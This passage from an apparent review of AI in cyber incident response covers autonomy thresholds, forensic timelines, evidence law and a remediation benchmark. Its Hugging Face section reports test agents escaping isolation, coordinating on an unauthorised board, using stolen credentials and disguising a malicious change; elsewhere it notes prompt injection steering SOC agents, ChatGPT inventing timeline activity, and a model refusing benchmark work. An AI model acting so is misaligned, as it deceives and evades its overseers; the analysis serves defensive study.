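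The simulation probably overstates how well human reviewers would perform. Their 28.7-minute delay came from an assumed distribution of working hours, not from measuring how long people take. The policy description includes a delay for reviewers but no error rate, and real analysts reviewing 76 alerts a day would make mistakes. At ten minutes each, 76 reviews would also take more than 12 hours of work, while six would take one hour.

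A stricter version required 95% confidence before isolating anything. It took 14 actions a day instead of 16, and wrongful actions fell from 2 to 1.3 a day. More than half of the actions it gave up would have been correct, so raising the confidence threshold was a fairly imprecise way to avoid mistakes, at least with this model.

The inequality covers only the decision to isolate, but the simulated policy combined that decision with the decision to close. An organisation could separate them by isolating at once when the LLM reports an attack with high confidence and sending every other alert to a person, including those the LLM classifies as benign. This would keep the fast isolations without letting the LLM close an alert about a real attack. The paper did not test this arrangement, which would leave about 60 reviews a day if each automatic action dealt with one alert. For a SOC that can't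 handle 60 reviews a day, deciding which alerts to close is more dangerous than deciding which computers to isolate.

The paper concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and consequences are limited. One of the wrongful actions outside that set isolated an engineer who was working on an incident, which would slow the response.

### Matching autonomy to the task

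An organisation needs a way to decide how much autonomy to give the AI if neither full automation nor universal approval is right. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for SOC work, from manual to fully autonomous, each with a role for people and a trust threshold that depends on the task. A team would give the AI more or less autonomy depending on the complexity of the work, the importance of the business operation and the trust the decision requires.

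They object to earlier schemes that treat autonomy as fixed or as either on or off. Under their approach, an AI system might close familiar phishing reports alone but need a person's approval before isolating a server. The system's level of autonomy could also change as people learn how reliable it is.

Except for the importance of the business operation, the factors resemble those in the inequality. Complexity is a sound reason to give the AI less autonomy because it makes it harder to know whether the AI's stated probability is correct. Trust relates to *p* in the same way, provided that it comes from a record of correct decisions and not from familiarity. The importance of the operation affects both sides of the inequality because it raises the cost of a wrongful shutdown and usually the cost of delay. A team that treated importance only as a reason to slow down would sometimes give the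 attacker time to take over the service.

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with an assistant in a simulated security operations centre. They adapted a ChatGPT-based model over two years, using event data, war games and exercises between attacking and defending teams. They report that the assistant reduced analysts' workload and improved the coordination of responses. A simulated centre is a reasonable place to practise handing tasks between people and AI, but no real customers are left unable to pay, so a firm can't use it to measure the costs it needs to set its own thresholds.

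### Fixed rules that decide when to ask

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the researchers built that uses fixed rules to determine how much human control an alert needs. It is designed for schools and universities, where many people may share one network address, so blocking it by mistake can cut them all off.

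The system starts with an alert that other software has already raised. A rule engine looks at properties such as the type of activity and how often it has occurred, and compares them with preset thresholds. It then assigns a severity and a playbook. What happens next depends on the severity:

- **High:** the system may block the address immediately, if current policy and safety checks allow it. An LLM explains the case afterwards.
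- **Medium:** an LLM prepares an analysis, and an administrator must approve the action.
- **Low:** the address goes on a watchlist, and repeated activity can raise the severity.

The LLM can't change the severity, choose the playbook or change the firewall. Other software checks its text and replaces anything unsupported with information from the rules or from a fixed set of reference notes. If the LLM fails, the response continues without it. An attacker who misled the model therefore couldn't directly cause or prevent a block, but could make it produce a bad explanation, which might sway the administrator in a medium-severity case.

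Several design details reduce the harm from a wrongful action. The system keeps a list of protected addresses and checks it when the alert arrives and again just before acting, in case someone has added an address in between. A block can expire after a set time, and an administrator can reverse it. The system can also slow traffic from an address instead of blocking it. Each of these makes *c* in the inequality smaller, so automatic action becomes reasonable in more cases.

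The system also records approval and execution separately. An administrator may approve a block that the firewall then fails to apply. If her screen showed only "approved", she might think the attack was over. If the system crashes while applying a block, it checks the firewall after restarting instead of simply repeating the action. When it can't tell whether the block is in place, it puts the case on hold for a person.

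Huynh and colleagues tested their system on one computer with simulated alerts. The rule engine gave the expected answer in all 30 boundary cases, and ten human-approval tests and twelve firewall tests also went as planned. These results show that the software follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good, because the team chose the thresholds for the experiment and didn't derive them from real network traffic. They also didn't measure how often the system would block innocent users.

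If 300 students behind one shared address open the same exam page at once, the burst of traffic resembles an attempt to overwhelm the server. Unless someone has put that address on the protected list, the rules could assign a high severity and block the whole group without human approval. Severity reflects how bad an attack would be, so it can be high even when an attack is unlikely and a mistaken block would do serious harm.

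The tests also give one of the few measurements of delay inside such a system. Processing an alert took about 33 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the LLM. When eight medium-severity alerts arrived together and the LLM could handle only one at a time, one of them waited almost two minutes before any administrator had seen it. High-severity alerts avoid this delay because the system applies the block before generating the explanation.

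For these familiar alerts, the LLM wasn't worth the wait. The rules and reference notes alone passed every predefined automatic check for a valid analysis in all 30 runs, compared with 18 of 30 when the LLM was added. The model was very small, at about 1.5 billion parameters, and analysts weren't asked whether the answers were useful. A larger model might do much better, particularly on an unfamiliar alert that no rule covers. But where a rule already exists, there is little reason to make containment depend on an LLM.

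### Authority granted in advance

An organisation can use fixed rules to make its decisions before an attack. Slankamenac recommends setting an AI agent's authority in advance according to what its actions could do. The agent can take actions that have limited impact and are easy to undo, such as isolating one laptop, with little or no approval. Its authority should shrink as actions become harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation or change who has access to what. Some actions should require approval, and the agent should be unable to take others at all.

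He objects to requiring human approval at every step because it can bring back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. A firm may automate the entire investigation and still have to wait for one person to approve the response. He would rather have people set the policy and approve only the few decisions with serious consequences.

Applied to the accounts firm, his principle might give a list like this one:

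| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who feels a mistake? | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office laptop | Yes, within minutes | One employee | Act and inform the lead |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Yes, within minutes | One employee | Act and inform the lead |
| Block an unfamiliar outside address | Yes | Anyone who needs that address | Act for one hour, then ask |
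| Disconnect the file server | The connection, but not a missed deadline | Payroll and a client | Ask, and call a second person after ten minutes |
| Disable the account that runs payroll | The account, but not the late wages | All staff | Ask |
| Delete a server or a backup | No | The whole firm | No permission |

Disabling an ordinary account is a borderline case because it changes someone's access but is easy to reverse. Practitioners disagree about automatic lockouts, and a firm whose help desk closes at night might reasonably require human approval before an account is disabled.

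Approving each action individually has an advantage over the list because the approver sees the evidence for that case and may know that the "intruder" is a colleague testing a new system. People who write the list have to guess what an attack will look like months later. But they can consult the finance manager, read the client's contract and argue about the payroll deadline, which the on-call lead can't easily do at 2:15 in the morning. Advance authority also makes it clear who accepted the risk. Slankamenac wants the organisation's leaders to say which processes must not stop and which can tolerate an agent acting immediately.

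He suggests that leaders might accept that "maybe one or two percent" of such actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse. That figure is one architect's example, and about one in eight of the simulated LLM's actions was wrongful. A rate of one in eight may still be acceptable for laptops, where the inequality favours automatic isolation by a wide margin, but it gives a firm little basis for promising its board that mistakes will stay below 2%. A firm can find its own rate in a trial where the agent only proposes isolations.

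A policy based on reversibility and reach should also limit how many actions the agent can take. Suppose a routine software update resembles malware, and the agent repeats the same mistake on every laptop that installs it, isolating them all. Each isolation complies with the policy because it affects one person and is easy to undo, but after 300 of them the firm can't work. The firm could let the agent isolate up to five laptops in ten minutes and require approval for more. That limit would delay containment during a fast ransomware outbreak, so the on-call lead should be able to raise it with a single instruction, such as permission for the next two hours to isolate any laptop that contacts a particular address.

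An attacker may also try to use the agent's authority. The agent reads emails, logs and tickets, and Slankamenac warns that an attacker who can add text to what it reads may push it towards a particular action. Isolating the security team's own laptops, for example, would help the attacker. Requiring a person's approval offers some protection if that person notices that the evidence is odd. When the agent is authorised in advance, the protection has to come from narrow permissions and a list of machines that it may never isolate without a person's approval.

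For the same reason, Slankamenac doesn't want the limits to exist only in the agent's instructions. An agent told never to disable an administrator's account without approval will probably comply, but if the rule matters, the agent's own account should lack the permission, and the software that carries out the action should block it until a person approves. The firm then doesn't have to rely on the model to judge when it can act without approval.

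## Forensic investigation and how it differs from live response

Isolating the laptop in the accounts case may stop the intruder, but the firm still has to find out what he did. Digital forensics means working this out from traces on computers and networks, in a way that a skeptic can check. A responder can reasonably isolate a laptop because an attack is likely, but an investigator who reports that the intruder copied a particular file needs a record of the copying, since a court or regulator may rely on the report months later.

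### The steps of an investigation

*Advancing Cyber Incident Timeline Analysis Through Rule-Based AI and Large Language Models* (Loumachi and Ghanem, 2024) divides forensic work into identification, collection, analysis and reporting. The human decisions are easier to see when the work is divided into five stages: preservation, collection, examination, timeline reconstruction and conclusion.

Preserving evidence means stopping it from changing or disappearing. Someone has to decide what to save first, and they usually choose whatever will disappear soonest. In the accounts case, the laptop's memory could be lost within minutes and the firewall may overwrite its logs after a week, while the file server's disk will probably still be there tomorrow.

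During collection, investigators make an exact copy, or forensic image, of each disk and work on the copy. They also need legal authority, such as consent or a search warrant. The firm owns the laptop, but the employee may have opened the phishing email on her own phone. Someone has to decide whether the phone matters enough to ask her for it.

Investigators then examine the copies for traces of the attack and decide what counts as proof. The remote-access program on the laptop shows that someone installed it, but the firm's IT staff might use the same program. A log entry showing that the account opened a file doesn't prove that the file left the building. The amount of proof needed depends on what the firm will do with it. A strong suspicion is enough to justify rebuilding a laptop, but accusing an employee of theft requires more.

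Arranging the traces in a timeline can change the explanation of the incident. If the remote-access program was on the laptop before the employee typed her password into the fake page, the intruder probably got in some other way. Clocks on different machines show different times and logs have gaps, so the investigator has to decide which clock to trust and how to describe the periods without records.

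The conclusion covers what happened, how certain the investigator is and sometimes who did it. Naming an outside attacker can usually wait. The foreign address may belong to a rented computer or to another victim, and the firm can disable the account without knowing the intruder's name. Attribution is more urgent when the firm suspects an insider, because before it restores the employee's account, it needs to know whether she fell for a fake page or took part in the theft.

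### Evidence in memory

A computer's working memory is volatile, meaning its contents disappear when the power goes off. It holds running programs, open network connections and sometimes passwords or encryption keys. Some malicious software runs only in memory, so a copy of the disk would not include it.

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) lists several well-meant actions that destroy evidence. Switching off a computer can erase the key that would decrypt the victim's files. Installing antivirus software can overwrite traces of the attack, and deleting a suspicious file removes one of those traces. The paper's example of preserving evidence is the 2013 arrest of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road online black market. Officers seized his laptop while it was on and logged in, before he could put the evidence out of reach by switching it off.

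Containment can destroy the same evidence, depending on the method. Isolating the laptop from the network leaves most of its memory intact, although active connections close and some malware deletes itself when it loses contact. Shutting the laptop down erases the memory permanently, and rebuilding it erases the disk as well. Isolation is also easy to undo, so a firm that authorises an AI agent in advance to "contain" laptops should specify network isolation and deny the agent permission to switch them off.

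Isolating the laptop first and copying its memory immediately afterwards usually avoids a conflict between the two aims. But ransomware that is already running can keep encrypting the laptop's disk without a network connection, so the responder has to choose between saving the remaining files and saving memory that may contain the key to decrypt the others. The memory is probably worth more if the laptop holds only copies of files from the server, but switching the laptop off may be better if it holds the only copy of this year's accounts and the encryption has just started.

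### Police officers in the first hour

A police officer who responds to a cybercrime complaint may have little technical training and no specialist to help. In the first hour, the officer has to carry out forensic duties under time pressure, deciding whether to disconnect the machine, what to photograph, what to save first and when to call the cybercrime team, without disrupting critical parts of the victim's organisation. Sleeba C and Nath surveyed the playbooks and AI systems that might help during that hour.

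Published advisories disagree. Some recommend shutting the computer down at once to stop ransomware from spreading, while others recommend disconnecting it from the network first. Sleeba C and Nath suggest that the difference may reflect national guidelines or particular situations, neither of which an officer will have time to consider in a panic.

An LLM can turn a vague description into advice, but the advice may depend on how the question is worded. Sleeba C and Nath asked DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, whether to turn off a computer that might have ransomware, and they published five of the answers. Three advised shutting it down and two advised against it. The model answered "yes" both when they asked whether it was safe to turn the machine off immediately and when they asked whether it was unsafe. An officer who is inclined to switch the computer off will probably ask whether doing so is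 safe and get the answer he expects.

This study demonstrates the problem but can't give an error rate. The two researchers chose the five answers as representative, all from one model, and no officers took part. They treated the questions as equivalent, but one described ransomware that was spreading, which is more urgent. Their "ground truth" answer was to avoid shutting down immediately, because a shutdown can erase memory and encryption keys. That is sound forensic advice, but it prioritizes evidence over files the victim might still save.

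Sleeba C and Nath consider an LLM that looks up approved guidance the most practical option for police. Agents need logs and connections to other software that many victims don't have, and playbooks may assume evidence that doesn't exist. But they warn that such an assistant can retrieve the wrong passage or invent an instruction, and that one wrong command could destroy evidence permanently. They call for testing it with the plain, incomplete questions an untrained officer would ask. For the shutdown question, a police force could choose a default in advance and print it on a card so that every officer gets the same answer.

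### Building a timeline with an LLM

After the first hour, evidence disappears more slowly and its volume becomes the main problem. Loumachi and Ghanem observe that common forensic tools analyse one type of artefact at a time and are often poor at connecting events from different sources. An artefact is a piece of data relevant to the investigation, such as a login record or a browser's history. Their system, GenDFIR, uses fixed rules to choose the artefacts and an LLM to connect them.

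Suppose the accounts firm has two million log entries from the night of the attack. Experts write rules that compare each entry with normal behaviour and keep the exceptions, such as logins from abroad, newly installed programs and accounts that opened more than 500 files in an hour. The rules might keep 4,000 entries. GenDFIR's rules only compare text or numbers and can't learn, so a person has to update them when attackers change their methods.

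The next step is retrieval. Software converts each of the 4,000 entries into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the investigator's question the same way and finds the entries whose numbers are closest, perhaps 40. The LLM receives those entries with the question and writes an account of what happened. Current models can read much more at once than those of 2024, so a team might now skip retrieval for 4,000 entries, but two million would still be too many to read at once.

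An analyst then has to check each claim against the raw record. In the accounts case, the check might look like this:

| Claim in the LLM's timeline | What the raw record contains | Analyst's decision |
|---|---|---|
| At 1:52 the intruder logged in with the stolen password | A login from abroad at 1:52 with the correct password | Keep the login; find separate evidence of how he got the password |
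| At 1:58 he installed a remote-access program | An installation at 1:51, on a laptop whose clock is seven minutes slow | Keep, and explain the correction |
| From 2:04 he sent 900 files to a server abroad | 900 opened files, but no log of data leaving the network | Keep the opening of the files; mark the transfer as unproven |
| At 2:09 he deleted log entries to hide his actions | No entries between 2:09 and 2:11 | Replace with "no records for two minutes" |

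This check is good at catching claims that go beyond the evidence, but it can't catch omissions. If the intruder also used a colleague's account, logged in through a computer in the firm's own country and opened 450 files an hour, the rules would drop all of those entries. The timeline would then wrongly imply that the intruder used only one account, even if every sentence in it was correct. The analyst has to search the two million entries again for other signs of the same intruder, such as the remote-access program on a second laptop.

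Loumachi and Ghanem tested GenDFIR on simulated incidents, which they wrote up as forensic case documents. In a simulation, the tester knows what really happened, but case documents are much tidier than a working firm's logs. Sleeba C and Nath also point out that GenDFIR starts from evidence that someone has already collected and structured. GenDFIR ran on a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. A more recent approach lets agents do the examination too. Sleeba C and Nath describe CyberSleuth, an agent that reads captured network traffic and application logs to work out which weakness an attacker used and whether the attack succeeded.

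### ChatGPT against human investigators

Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026), in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, also found this tendency to fill gaps. They gave ChatGPT incomplete copies of an Android phone's memory and asked for a timeline of the user's activity. ChatGPT invented activity for the missing periods, so its timeline looked complete. The human investigator marked the gaps and left them empty.

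Sudhakaran and Kshetri describe similar failures in four other scenarios. Given 20 memory copies, half of them infected, ChatGPT wrote a 15-page report that labelled several harmless system processes as malicious. ChatGPT also named an attacker from email headers, which a sender can forge, and judged a faked video to be authentic. In the remaining scenario, it looked for insider threats in logs from several kinds of device. Sudhakaran and Kshetri conclude that investigators should combine AI's speed with human oversight.

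These errors are plausible, but the comparison is too weak to show how often ChatGPT makes them or how much better people are. The human investigators worked in the research team's own laboratory, and the researchers who judged ChatGPT's answers came from the same laboratory and knew which answers were the AI's. The team had also "carefully crafted" the scenarios to expose ChatGPT's weaknesses. This is a reasonable way to find failures, but it doesn't compare ChatGPT with people fairly, because the team designed no equally difficult scenarios to expose the humans' weaknesses.

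The test was also small, with 20 cases or prompts, so even a careful count would leave wide uncertainty. If ChatGPT had wrongly flagged three of the ten clean memory copies, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. Some prompts also asked for conclusions the evidence could not support, such as "Determine the attacker's identity based on the email header metadata." This wording encourages guessing, and a prompt that allowed ChatGPT to answer "unknown" might have produced a better result.

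The conclusion about combining AI and people may still be right, but it needs a different test. Independent examiners could investigate cases with known answers, some using AI and some not, and judges could score the reports without knowing who or what wrote them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators of an incident in July 2026 had little choice about using AI. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known weaknesses in software. Instead, about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack.

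In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their inquiry into what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens. If all 1,300 were that long, three people reading full time would need more than 20 years.

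The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large groups of other agents, read the material and pick out a few passages for people to inspect. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators read the selected passages and spot-checked the agents' work as much as they could, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For some episodes in the published report, no person had read the transcript closely enough to confirm what happened. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

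The investigators also checked the data. They took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and compared them with 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. These checks support the broad timeline, but they don't test the AI's explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

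Some of the AI's errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change.

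Another problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help examine the evidence, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found no case in which it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also had to consider that agents might have tampered with some of the records.

Collecting more evidence corrected at least one misunderstanding. During the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought the word "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, usually belonging to an agent that had organised much of the work.

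OpenAI's containment measures limited what the investigators could examine. On 6 July, after finding that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that agents had left there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. After the attack, OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from questioning the model or rerunning it to test their explanations.

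Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both claims are credible, and together they suggest that trust in each finding should depend on how people could check it. Anyone with the data can recount the messages, but the conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored depends more on interpretation, and therefore on passages that an unreliable AI had selected.

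### Chain of custody

An investigator's findings also depend on whether anyone could have changed the evidence. To detect changes, investigators calculate a hash, a short string of characters computed from every bit of a file or disk. If they copy the laptop's disk and the hashes match, the copy is almost certainly identical to the original. The chain of custody records how the copy is handled from then on. If its hash still matches a year later, the contents have not changed.

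Memory is harder to handle because it changes constantly. A second copy taken a minute later will have a different hash, so the hash can only show that the first copy hasn't been altered since the investigator made it. The record of who captured the memory, and with which tool, therefore matters more.

An LLM that reads a copy of the evidence leaves the original untouched, but its output also needs a record. The investigator should save the prompt, the model's name and version, the log entries it received, its full answer and the name of whoever checked that answer. Sending evidence to an outside AI service adds another company to the list of those who have held it. An agent with permission to change live systems can alter evidence as it works, which is another reason to give it its own account.

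Sleeba C and Nath warn that failures in the chain of custody often lead courts to exclude evidence. Their example is a 2024 case that an American court dismissed because the plaintiff had deliberately deleted text messages. Deliberately destroying evidence is more serious than leaving a gap in the paperwork, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat an incident responder's honest mistake.

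### Machine-generated evidence in court

A perfect chain of custody can show that a document is the AI's original report, but the report may still be wrong. US federal courts treat authenticity and reliability separately. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains how the committee he chairs has tried to apply this distinction to AI.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already applies when an expert witness relies on AI. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule doesn't clearly apply when someone presents AI output without an expert. A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that a computer process produced a record, but Furman's committee stresses that this doesn't make the information reliable. In an article abstract posted in Legal Theory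 Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no current problem.

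In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing tests with a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and whether someone can reproduce its output. An LLM timeline could be impossible to reproduce if the vendor has since withdrawn the model.

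The rule has made little progress since. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard from experts on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Security products often mix the two, so they would be hard to classify. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

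The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, and is holding it in reserve. The party alleging a fake would have to offer evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is waiting partly because few courts have faced the problem. Baker Botts reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

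Ontario is closer to adopting specific rules, though only for civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the text was due in November. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), an article by a member of the drafting subcommittee, says the proposals would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. As of 18 November, the province's Attorney General had not approved them. The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that existing rules could cover AI evidence.

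A firm that keeps its prompts and outputs will be better prepared under any of these rules, although it may be unable to disclose how a vendor trained a commercial model. The firm can avoid much of this problem by using the LLM only to find evidence. If the investigator can cite a log entry for every claim in the timeline, she can ask the court to rely on the logs and her own reading of them. She would have to defend the LLM's judgement if a claim had no other support.

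### Time pressure and forensic work compared

The evidence that time pressure affects AI-assisted work is indirect. Sleeba C and Nath tested no officers, and neither Sudhakaran and Kshetri nor Wijk and colleagues gave people the same task under different deadlines. The usual contrast between rushed live response and careful forensic work is therefore an inference from the nature of the two kinds of work. To test it, researchers could plant errors in an AI-written timeline, give some analysts ten minutes and others two hours, and count the errors that each group accepted.

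A later deadline may not be enough by itself. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators faced no attacker but still had to accept analysis they couldn't fully check, because six days was short for so much material. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of an AI incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

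Forensic work also includes both urgent and less urgent tasks. Preserving memory is as urgent as containment, and mistakes in it are harder to correct. The later analysis can usually wait for a second opinion.

| | Live response | Forensic work |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Often minutes, depending on how fast the attacker moves | Minutes for volatile memory, days or weeks for logs, and up to months for conclusions |
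| Cost of delay | The attacker reaches more systems or steals more data | Early on, evidence disappears; later, people wait longer for answers |
| Cost of error | The business stops unnecessarily, or the attack continues | Investigators lose evidence, accuse the wrong person or misreport what the attacker took |
| Reversibility | High for isolating a laptop, low for a missed payroll deadline | None for lost memory; high for analysis of a preserved copy, until someone acts on the result |
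| Checking | A brief look at the AI's evidence before the action, or a review afterwards | Claim by claim against the raw record, with a second examiner if needed; only samples when the volume is too great |

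## Removing the attacker and restoring systems

By the time the investigators in the accounts case know roughly what the intruder did, the laptop is still cut off, the employee's account is still disabled and staff want both back. The firm has to decide whether it has found all the intruder's access, whether to clean or rebuild each machine, which service to restore first and when the incident is over. All four decisions depend on technical evidence, but also on deadlines, contracts and how much risk the firm will accept.

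### Finding every way back in

A foothold is anything that lets an attacker return, such as a stolen password, a hidden program or a new account. Attackers often set up several so that losing one doesn't lock them out. Security staff call the methods that survive a restart or a clean-up "persistence".

Missing a single foothold can undo the rest of the work. If the intruder left five footholds and the team has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is about 59%. If another day of searching raised the chance for each foothold to 95%, the chance of finding all five would rise to about 77%.

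An extra day of searching may keep 40 people away from the shared drive. An analyst can estimate what more searching might find, but the finance manager knows what a day without the drive would cost the company. Staff outside the security team may also be able to tell whether something is an attacker's foothold. A support account that appeared three weeks ago could belong to the intruder or to the payroll supplier, and deleting the supplier's account might stop the next payroll run.

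### Cleaning or rebuilding a system

Cleaning a system means removing the malicious items the team has found and leaving everything else in place. Rebuilding means wiping the system, installing fresh software and restoring the data from a backup. Cleaning is usually quicker, but rebuilding can also remove footholds that nobody has found.

If rebuilding removes every foothold on the machine, it is the cheaper choice when *q* × *L* > *B*. Here *q* is the probability that cleaning misses a foothold, *L* is the loss if the attacker uses it and *B* is the extra cost of rebuilding. With a *q* of 10%, invented figures for the accounts firm might look like this:

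| | Laptop | File server |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attacker returns | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected loss from cleaning | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Extra cost of rebuilding | $500 | $60,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Rebuild | Clean |

Most of the $60,000 cost of rebuilding the server comes from two days of downtime just before payday. Early in the month, with identical technical evidence, the same downtime might cost $10,000, and rebuilding would be the cheaper option.

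Rebuilding also fails if the backup contains the foothold. If the intruder first got in nine days ago, last night's backup may include his program. A ten-day-old backup is safer, but staff would have to re-enter more than a week of invoices. The team could instead reinstall the software, check the recent data files, and restore only those. With any of these options, the intruder can get back in if the stolen password still works.

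### What returns first, and when the incident ends

Technical dependencies limit the order of restoration. Staff can't use the file server until the login system works, and payroll can't run without the file server. Within those limits, the firm has to choose whether to restore payroll first or service for the client who pays for round-the-clock access. An AI system can propose an order, but somebody has to ask the client to find out whether they would accept a day's delay.

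Different teams can do some of this work at the same time. During the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack on the UK's National Health Service, containment took about eight hours, installing the missing fixes took about five days, and fully restoring services took about a week. Different groups worked in parallel, which roughly halved the total time. However, a team that reconnects a computer before another team has fixed it may expose it to the same attack.

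No test can prove that an intruder has gone, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations typically went unnoticed for 14 days, so three quiet days after restoration are weak evidence that the intruder has gone. The incident lead can report what the team has searched and fixed, but an executive with authority over the remaining risk is better placed to declare the incident over, since continuing means paying for overtime and keeping restrictions in place. If the executive declares it over too early, analysts return to other work and may stop looking for the intruder.

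### How AI agents performed on compromised machines

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well AI agents investigate a machine after an attack and plan its repair. The benchmark contains disk copies from ten cloud computers running Linux or Windows. The researchers attacked each computer over a network, using weaknesses such as poor passwords, exposed services and a malicious software package. They based the mix of scenarios on 372 real compromised computers.

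Each agent received a read-only disk copy, the alerts from a security product, and the results of checks for software weaknesses and unsafe settings. It had to write reports on the intrusion, the weaknesses and the settings, along with a plan for fixing the problems. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts, so an agent that relied on alerts alone would miss most of those actions.

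The researchers divided the work into 280 checkpoints. For detection, an agent could earn up to three points per checkpoint: one for finding the problem, one for citing evidence and one for identifying the cause. For planning, it could earn one point for a correct fix and another if the plan was complete and covered checks and side effects. Three LLMs graded the reports. A security expert also graded a sample of 60 checkpoints, and the expert's scores differed from the LLMs' by only 0.15 points on average.

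Wang and colleagues tested 23 models with the same agent software. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine computers) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest average scores, but they exclude the tenth computer, which it refused to investigate on safety grounds. Counting that refusal as zero would lower its detection score to about 71% and its planning score to about 59%, which is below Claude Sonnet 4.5's planning score. Firms should test for refusals before an incident or have a second model available.

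No model found every problem on even one computer and planned fixes for them all. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning fixes, usually because it proposed a sensible first step and left out the rest. For instance, a model might plan to stop a malicious program but not to replace the passwords the attacker had stolen.

The agents were also better at finding malicious files and programs than at finding persistence, with average detection scores of 75% and 59%. On one Linux computer, all 23 models found the program that was mining cryptocurrency, but 15 missed an instruction hidden in a file that runs whenever the administrator opens a command line. A conventional scanner scored only 2% on persistence across the benchmark, so the agents could still be a useful addition to a human search.

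On one Windows computer, the attacker guessed a weak help-desk password and then took control through a service with unsafe permissions. Most agents found the disguised programs installed afterwards, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing both the password and the permissions. A firm that followed most of the other plans would have removed the attacker's programs but left the original route open.

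Agents also gave little attention to the business. On another computer, they almost never recommended checking that a legitimate application still worked after the clean-up. They rarely suggested safely repeating an attack to confirm that a fix had worked.

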